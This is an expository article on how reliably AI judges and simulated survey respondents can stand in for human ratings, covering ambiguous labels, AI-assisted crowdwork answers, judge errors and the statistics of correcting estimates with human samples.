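More raters don't solve the problem. Here are three groups of 100 people who look identical under forced choice, assuming that those who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose:

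| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "yes" | 35 | 20 | 0 |
| Accept only "no" | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| Accept both | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Say "yes" when forced to choose | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Find "yes" reasonable | 35 | 50 | 70 |

If the website removes comments that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic, it should keep the comment in the first case and remove it in the other two. Forced choice gives 35% every time. In general,

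p = y + f · b

where p is the share who say "yes", y is the share who accept only "yes", b is the share who accept both, and f is the fraction of those who say "yes" when they have to choose. Researchers observe p, and infinitely many combinations of y, f and b produce it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers reveal the response sets only if the instructions tell raters what to do when several answers seem reasonable. Adding a "maybe" option, and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable, would be enough here.

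They tested how much this affects the choice of a judge, using eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked each model for a single answer and, separately, for every answer it found reasonable, then measured how often a judge that gave the negative answer also accepted the positive one. On the fluency of summaries, this rate ranged from about 10% to 53% across judges. In the table above, it would be 0% for the first group, 23% for the second (15 of the 65 who say "no") and 54% for the third.

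The people who rated these items gave only single answers, so nobody knew their response sets. Guerdan and colleagues simulated these sets, trying values across the range they had seen in the judges. They then picked the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices and checked how well it filtered content and estimated how common a property is.

The forced-choice ranking was sometimes nearly reversed. On toxicity, it placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of eight. Mistral Small was the best judge when measured against the simulated response sets, and Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. In the conference version by Guerdan and colleagues, which includes a ninth model, the largest loss is 31%. On summary fluency, one common selection method chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that choice added 28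 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

These examples show how wrong the choice can go, but other tasks showed no reversal. One forced-choice measure compares the spread of people's answers with the spread of the judge's answers when it rates the same item repeatedly. It did almost as well as response sets until about 20% to 30% of the people who gave a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. Since the human response sets were simulated, the study doesn't measure how often real raters exceed that level. It also assumes the figure is the same for every item in a task, although some comments are surely more ambiguous than others.

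The remedy needs fairly little data. The researchers used both kinds of rating for only 100 items to estimate how people resolve their doubts, and the judges they chose were almost as good as those they chose with full information. Raters do have to work harder, because they must consider every answer instead of stopping at the first that seems right.

### Careless and AI-written answers

Researchers also have to trust that people gave the ratings themselves. SummEval dates from before ChatGPT, but people paid to rate text online today may ask a chatbot for their answers. This is a particular problem when validating an AI judge, because it can raise the judge's agreement with the supposedly human ratings.

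Suppose a judge matches genuine raters on 70% of items and matches ratings copied from a chatbot on 95%. The measured agreement is a harmless 70.25% if 1% of the ratings are copied, but it rises to 80% if 40% are. The panel's reliability will probably rise too, since ratings copied from similar chatbots tend to match one another.

Published rates of AI use in surveys vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three cases: people who ask a chatbot for help, AI agents that complete a survey after somebody gives them the link, and AI agents that run their own accounts on a survey platform. The third is much harder to do because the agent has to build up a believable history.

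Four studies measured AI use in online surveys in different ways. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their 712,930 submissions on the survey platform Prolific. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a summer 2025 survey about drones and looked for signs of AI use such as pasted text. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used five tests for AI agents, including typing patterns and instructions in transparent text that only software would read. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) reports an automated check for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms.

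| Study | What it counted | Prolific | Amazon Mechanical Turk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT helped with an answer | 1% | – |
| Xu and Malkin | People who probably used AI for at least one written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 6% | 41% |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Suspected automated agents | 1% or less | 11–16% |

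The problem looks small on Prolific. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 6% of Prolific participants failed a test, compared with 2.4% of people who took the survey in person, and the difference could be due to chance. Mechanical Turk did badly every time, although the studies by Xu and Malkin and by Zhang and colleagues each tested 100 people or fewer in the comparison. Amazon stopped accepting new Mechanical Turk customers at the end of July 2026, but researchers still use older datasets collected there.

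A low average rate of AI use among raters can hide a higher rate in a particular project. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026) puts reported AI use at nearly a third in text-heavy crowdwork, which includes much of the work of rating chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found that 5% of the workers made 64% of the AI-assisted submissions. One such worker has almost no effect on a survey of 2,000 people but supplies a third of the ratings on a panel of three.

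Ratings are no safer from AI use than written answers. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 53% of the assisted submissions involved a rating, a choice or another short fixed answer, which Prolific's optional detector for AI-written text doesn't check. Researchers paid workers for 99.6% of assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision had been made. The true rate of AI use may be higher than 1%, because most of these workers also used AI services that the study didn't track, or lower, because people who use ChatGPT every week aren't typical of all workers.

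AI-written answers can change a survey's conclusions. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete online surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 in person. After the researchers removed the suspected AI answers, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Careless people may do more damage to online data than AI. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Justin Sulik estimates that 5% to 10% of online data are junk, depending on the platform. CloudResearch, which sells access to survey respondents and fraud-detection tools, reported in a 2026 presentation that 18% to 32% of respondents on three platforms were flagged as problematic or fraudulent.

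Random answers lower the agreement between people and a judge, but other careless answers bias the results. Some respondents say "yes" to almost everything, perhaps to qualify for more surveys. If 5% of respondents do this, a survey will report that 5% of people do something that nobody does. The Association for Psychological Science describes a 2020 survey that reported Americans drinking bleach to prevent COVID-19, and attempts to repeat it found serious problems with the data. If a synthetic persona correctly answered that it had never drunk bleach, the answer could count as wrong against such data.

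The platforms reply that AI agents are rare and that their checks can catch them. Bradley (2026), Prolific's chief executive, writes in *The AI agent debate in online research* that the company checks identities and will refund twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. He considers inattentive people the more pressing problem. He puts the cost of a good respondent at $8.26 on platforms that recruit their own participants, as Prolific does, and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to many panels.

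Prolific paid for the study of 5,200 respondents that produced both figures and the claim that agents are rare. Two of the study's authors work for the company, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The political scientist Sean Westwood, who built an AI agent that passed standard survey checks, objects that outsiders can't test Prolific's detection tool. However, Zhang and colleagues' results support the company on the main point. Using their own tests, they also found that Prolific had the lowest failure rate of seven platforms.

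### When the judge is at fault

People can also blame flawed human ratings when the judge is bad. That excuse doesn't work in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, where the nine human raters agreed almost perfectly. They scored answers from GPT-2, a tiny language model from 2019, on a scale from 0 to 100. Scores from two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had correlations of only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average human score, and were on average 23 and 10 points too high.

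Agreement this close is unusual, and it may partly reflect how bad GPT-2's answers were. It also doesn't prove that the nine people were right, as the SummEval crowd shows. But on the 60 answers to maths questions, Qwen's correlation with the human ratings was 0.51 and LLaMA's was 0.03. Since one judge could predict these ratings moderately well, the ratings can't explain LLaMA's failure. Both judges are small and old, so the study is weak evidence of how often today's best models fail in this way.

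SummEval contains a similar case, in which Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 agreed with the experts on fluency less than chance would predict. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tested probes, which are simple statistical models that predict the experts' ratings from a judge's internal activity. The probes' agreement with the experts (alpha) was between 0.42 and 0.60. The experts' ratings were therefore predictable, and the judges' internal activity contained much of the relevant information that their scores failed to reflect properly.

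In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), the AI judges are clearly wrong on some measures, but on others the human ratings vary too much to be a usable standard. Three trained annotators and two judges, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, scored 242 conversations between customers and the automated phone agents of a shop and a telecom company. For each measure, the researchers divided the gap between the highest and lowest annotator by the annotators' average. The result was 11% for whether the agent got key details right, but 77% for whether it achieved the customer's goal after mishearing something.

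On safety, the annotators agreed reasonably well, and the judges didn't match any of them. The annotators' average scores for avoiding unsafe irreversible actions in the telecom calls ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, while both judges averaged about 0.2. Singh and colleagues think the instructions are partly responsible. When a customer's SIM card is locked, the safe course is to pass the call to a human, but the judges sometimes credited the agent for doing so and sometimes penalised it for not finishing the job. The annotators could use their knowledge of the situation to decide cases the instructions didn't cover clearly.

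Both the human annotators and the AI judge had difficulty counting how many turns an agent needed to recover from an error. In one set of telecom calls, the three annotators' counts averaged 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns, while those of the judge, GPT-4.1, averaged about 0.2. The judge's average must be too low, because a recovery takes at least one turn by definition. But a developer would have to multiply it by 6, 22 or 9 to correct it, depending on which annotator was used as the standard.

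Singh and colleagues recommend adjusting the judges' scores on measures where the annotators agree, and improving the instructions where they don't, because "a scale correction cannot fix an unstable target." They didn't fit any corrections, so their advice is untested. In their data, one annotator's scores for the shop are identical in all three versions of the experiment, and a few human scores for "recall", normally a share between 0 and 1, are above 1. These oddities make small differences between the annotators and the judges hard to trust, but the difference was large in the telecom calls, where the annotators' scores for avoiding irreversible actions were at least four times the judges' average.

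## Why correction cannot outrun the human labels

Human ratings are expensive and often flawed. Better AI judges and better statistics can reduce the number of ratings needed, but by how much depends on how well the model predicts people's ratings. Neither can remove an error that the human raters share.

### How far model ratings stretch a human sample

The weighted correction starts from the human average and adjusts it using the model's ratings. If the model has rated so many items that its overall average is practically exact, chance enters only through the n items that people have also rated. With Y for the human rating of an item, M for the model's rating and λ for the weight,

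variance = Var(Y − λM) / n = [Var(Y) − 2λ · Cov(Y, M) + λ² · Var(M)] / n

This is smallest when λ = Cov(Y, M) / Var(M). Substituting that weight gives

variance = (1 − ρ²) · Var(Y) / n

where ρ is the correlation between human and model ratings across items. The human sample alone has a variance of Var(Y) / n, so correction makes n ratings as precise as a larger number would be:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

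| Correlation between human and model ratings | What 100 human ratings are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.5 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

Most of the gain comes at very high correlations. A researcher needs a correlation of 0.95 to manage with a tenth of the human ratings. In the earlier example of 200 doubly rated answers, the judge that disagreed with people on 32 of them has a correlation of 0.60, so correction makes the 200 human ratings worth about 310. The judge that disagreed on 60 makes them worth about 211.

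For pass/fail verdicts, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method using only the judge's verdicts and a random sample of human labels does better than the weighted correction. Saving more labels therefore requires a judge whose verdicts correlate better with people's.

In surveys, the correlations are usually low. The answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins had a correlation of about 0.2 with those of the people they imitated, so using the twins would make 100 respondents as informative as 104. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the correction to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data to predict the answers of people who weren't interviewed. Conventional statistical models increased the effective sample size by 7% to 12% when estimating averages, and language models helped less.

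Better models may not help much, because people's answers are hard to predict from the facts researchers usually have. Wei and Zhu describe a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at 15. On the most predictable outcome, material hardship, the best entry explained about 23% of the variance. With predictions that accurate, 100 interviews would be only as informative as 130 interviews without predictions.

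### When the judge is no better than the system

AI judges can reach higher correlations than survey personas, but Dorner and colleagues found a limit when a judge grades a system at least as good as itself. If the judge is right at least half the time but makes at least as many errors as the system has failures, correction can at most double the value of the human labels.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are bad, and the judge is wrong about 50 answers. The most useful judge with that many errors flags all 50 bad answers and 50 good ones by mistake. Nobody needs to check the 900 it passes, but each flagged answer is as likely to be good as bad. Without the judge, the variance per answer is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. With it, only a tenth of the answers are uncertain, each with a variance of 0.25, so the average variance is 0.025. The judge therefore reduces the variance by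 a factor of 0.0475 / 0.025 = 1.9.

A judge that distributes its 50 errors differently is less useful. If it passes every answer, it still agrees with people on 95% of them, but its verdicts contain no information, so the factor is 1. In general, the factor can't exceed twice the share of good answers, so it approaches 2 only when failures are rare.

This limit seriously restricts safety tests. If a system fails 1% of the time, a judge with 98% agreement makes twice as many errors as the system has failures, so the limit applies. A judge that makes half as many errors as the system has failures could at best make the human labels as useful as four times as many, and one that makes a tenth as many errors could at best make them as useful as twenty times as many.

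The saving is much smaller if the system correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. In that case, the factor is at most 1.125 for questions with two possible answers. In the earlier example, where a judge with 80% accuracy reversed the order of two better systems, 100 human labels with correction would be worth only about 101 without it.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the factor for real judges on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and TruthfulQA, and on the human votes from MT-Bench. With plain verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when the strongest models of 2024 graded a far weaker one, Llama 2 7B, on MMLU. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The researchers also checked each of MMLU's 57 subjects separately, in case a judge that was weaker overall was stronger in some of them. When GPT-4 graded two better models,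 the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

These models are old, but the theorem applies to newer judges too. It also applies to people, so if crowdworkers make more errors than the system does, adding their labels helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert labels.

The condition doesn't hold when judging is much easier than answering. For example, checking whether a chatbot admitted to being an AI takes less skill than giving good advice. It also doesn't hold for cheap, weak systems, or when developers have enough data to train a specialised evaluator. Even when the limit doesn't apply, the saving may be small. The better judge in the running example agrees with people on 84% of answers from a chatbot that is right 70% of the time, but its factor is only about 1.55.

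### How many respondents a model is worth

When a model estimates survey results directly, researchers can express its accuracy as a number of people. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, call a model worth r respondents if its estimates are on average as accurate as a random sample of r people:

r = V / G

For each question, V is the sum of θ(1 − θ) over the answer options, where θ is the share of people who choose an option. G is the sum of the squared errors in the model's estimates of those shares. The researchers average both over many questions, because a model can be right about a single question by luck. If people split 60/40 and the model estimates 70/30, V is 0.48, G is 0.02 and r is 24.

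A researcher who has interviewed n people can count the model's estimate as r more interviews, so the combined result is, on average, as informative as n + r interviews. Bang and colleagues measured r for sixteen models on 961 older survey questions and 250 from polls conducted after the models were trained.

| | Older questions | New polls |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 6 | 7 |
| Best model | 23 | 49 |
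| All sixteen, if their errors were unrelated | 207 | 331 |
| All sixteen combined | 25 | 50 |

The best model was Claude Fable 5.2. The new polls came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models do better, which probably explains their higher figures. Memorization may have inflated some of the figures for older polls. Fable was as useful as answers from 345 people on the General Social Survey, which researchers cite widely, but only as useful as answers from 13 to 79 people on the other six survey programmes.

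Combining models hardly helped because they make the same mistakes. When the best model was off by more than five percentage points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. If the errors of two equally good models have a correlation of c, their average is worth 2 / (1 + c) times as much as either model alone, which is only 1.11 times as much at a correlation of 0.8.

Correction multiplies the human sample, so the number of ratings it adds grows with the sample, whereas r, the number of respondents the model is worth, stays the same. Adding 23 respondents nearly doubles a sample of 25 but makes almost no difference to a sample of 1,000. The figure of 23 is also an average over questions, and the tenth of questions on which the best model did worst accounted for half of its squared error, so someone who needs the answer to a single question can't rely on the model being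 worth 23 people there.

Other researchers count equivalent people differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable:

- Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, ask how many simulated answers a researcher can use before the confidence interval becomes too narrow to be trusted. They compare a model to a call centre with a fixed staff: calling a million times only reveals what the staff think. GPT-4o had a "staff" of about 58 on opinion questions, but no model they tested had many more than 20 on school maths questions.
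- Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, ask how many people's data a conventional statistical model needs to predict individuals as well as a language model does. The answer was about 20 for hourly wages and 600 for home ownership.
- *Synthetic social data* (2025) compares small human samples with six models' answers to the World Values Survey. Two people came closer to the full human result than the model did in 60.8% of cases.

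### Errors that the raters share

All these calculations treat the human answers as correct. Suppose instead that each human rating consists of the right rating T, a bias b that all the raters share, and random noise E that averages zero:

Y = T + b + E

Writing "avg" for the average over endless repetitions, the corrected estimate comes to

avg(M) + avg(Y) − avg(M) = avg(Y) = avg(T) + b

The model's ratings cancel out of the corrected estimate on average, which leaves the human raters' bias in place. If people pass 70% of answers when only 65% deserve it, the corrected estimate centres on 70% however many answers the model rates. This would happen even with a perfect judge, because it would pass the right 65% and the correction would add five points to match the raters.

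More labels from the same people make the stated margin of error more misleading. In the running example, with 200 human labels and a bias of five points, the 95% interval contains the right figure about half the time. With 800 labels, that drops to about 3% of the time, because the interval has narrowed around the wrong number.

By Bang and colleagues' measure, if the correct pass rate is 65%, unlimited labels that overstate it by five percentage points are as accurate as about 91 unbiased labels. If they overstate it by ten points, they are only as accurate as 23. A small sample of careful expert ratings can therefore be more accurate than any number of ratings from a biased crowd.

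A researcher can correct a crowd's ratings in the same way as a model's, by having experts rate a random subset of the same items. This removes the crowd's bias but leaves any bias the experts have. If the experts are equally lenient towards two systems, the comparison between them is still right, but if they favour one system's style, the correction will preserve that preference.

Random noise is less harmful, because it averages out over enough labels. If the human ratings have a reliability of 0.5, estimating an average equally precisely takes twice as many rated items as it would with noise-free ratings. Noise also limits how much a judge can help. A judge's correlation with the ratings cannot exceed the square root of their reliability, so even a perfect judge can multiply the effective size of a human sample by at most 1 / (1 − reliability). That limit is 2 at a reliability of 0.5 and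 1.25 at 0.2.

Raters' random mistakes cancel out only when there are as many in one direction as in the other. Suppose raters give the wrong pass/fail verdict on a random 10% of answers, and 1% of the answers are bad. They will pass a tenth of the bad answers and fail a tenth of the far more numerous good ones, so they will report a failure rate of 10.8%.

### Where to spend scarce labels

People's answers can also be used to train the model, which may improve it but leaves fewer answers for correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested this trade-off using an American diet survey and two opinion questions. They simulated respondents with four small models, either prompting them or fine-tuning them (training them further on survey answers). Without correction, each method's average error was between 35% and 86% of the true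 value. A crude baseline, which used people's previous-day answers for diet and random answers for the opinion questions, had an error of 24%.

Correction with 100 human answers cut the average error to between 3% and 5%. The corrected estimates relied mostly on the human answers, since the average weight on the model's ratings was between 0.05 and 0.3 depending on the question. At best, adding the models' ratings made the 100 human answers as useful as 114. Correcting the overall average also didn't improve the estimates for every group. For women, the error in the diet estimate rose from 4.6% to 7.3%.

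The researchers then divided 1,000 human answers from the diet survey between fine-tuning and correction. The error was lowest when they used 20% for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. They didn't report a split with no fine-tuning, which might have had an even lower error. Under the formula for effective sample size, using a fifth of the answers for fine-tuning improves precision only if it cuts the model's unexplained variance by more than a fifth. In this experiment, model answers added only about 1% to the effective sample size even when most of the human answers were used for fine-tuning. Krsteski and colleagues also treat survey answers as the truth. If people forget to report snacks, the corrected estimate leaves out those snacks too.

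When a survey has many questions, more people should answer the ones the model predicts badly. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts who would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte but not who wants to ban gas stoves. The standard rule is to make the number of respondents for each question proportional to the standard deviation of what the model leaves unexplained. If answers to both questions vary equally, and the model's correlation with people's answers is 0.8 on one and 0 on the other, the first needs 60 respondents for every 100 on the second. But nobody knows these correlations before asking people.

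A similar problem arises when experts can check only some of a judge's verdicts. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) distinguishes two reasons a judge may be uncertain about an item. The judge may lack information about what people think, in which case more labels help, or people may disagree, in which case more labels only confirm the disagreement. Lail's method estimates the two separately and sends experts the items where the judge lacks information, rather than simply those it seems least sure about.

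Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, choosing a tenth of them for extra labels. The method removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But picking the items with the fewest labels worked about as well, so the test doesn't yet justify the more complicated method. The judge's own confidence was a poor guide. In another experiment, GPT-5.6 Terra predicted how loaded dice would fall. Its average confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description of the dice contained no useful information, and 15 when its predictions were almost exact.

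Labels chosen this way aren't a random sample. To correct the judge's average as well, a researcher has to set aside some randomly chosen items or give more weight to labels on items that were less likely to be selected.

For surveys, Bang and colleagues compared two ways of allocating an average of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and adding the best model's estimates was worth 81 respondents per question. Asking 100 people half the questions, and giving the model their answers to help estimate the rest, was worth 72. If a survey has to leave questions out, real answers to the others still help far more than extra models. On a set of weekly American polls, Fable alone was worth 31 people. Adding twelve other models raised this to 33, while showing Fable the real results of three other questions raised it to 38.5.

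The gain was largest for subgroups such as young voters. On its own, Fable was as useful as interviewing 27 members of a group, and this rose to 163 when the prompt included the real result for the whole population. Bang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the overall result well instead of interviewing many extra people from each group, except in populations with little presence online. On surveys from Africa and Latin America, even the best model was no more useful than interviewing 17 people.
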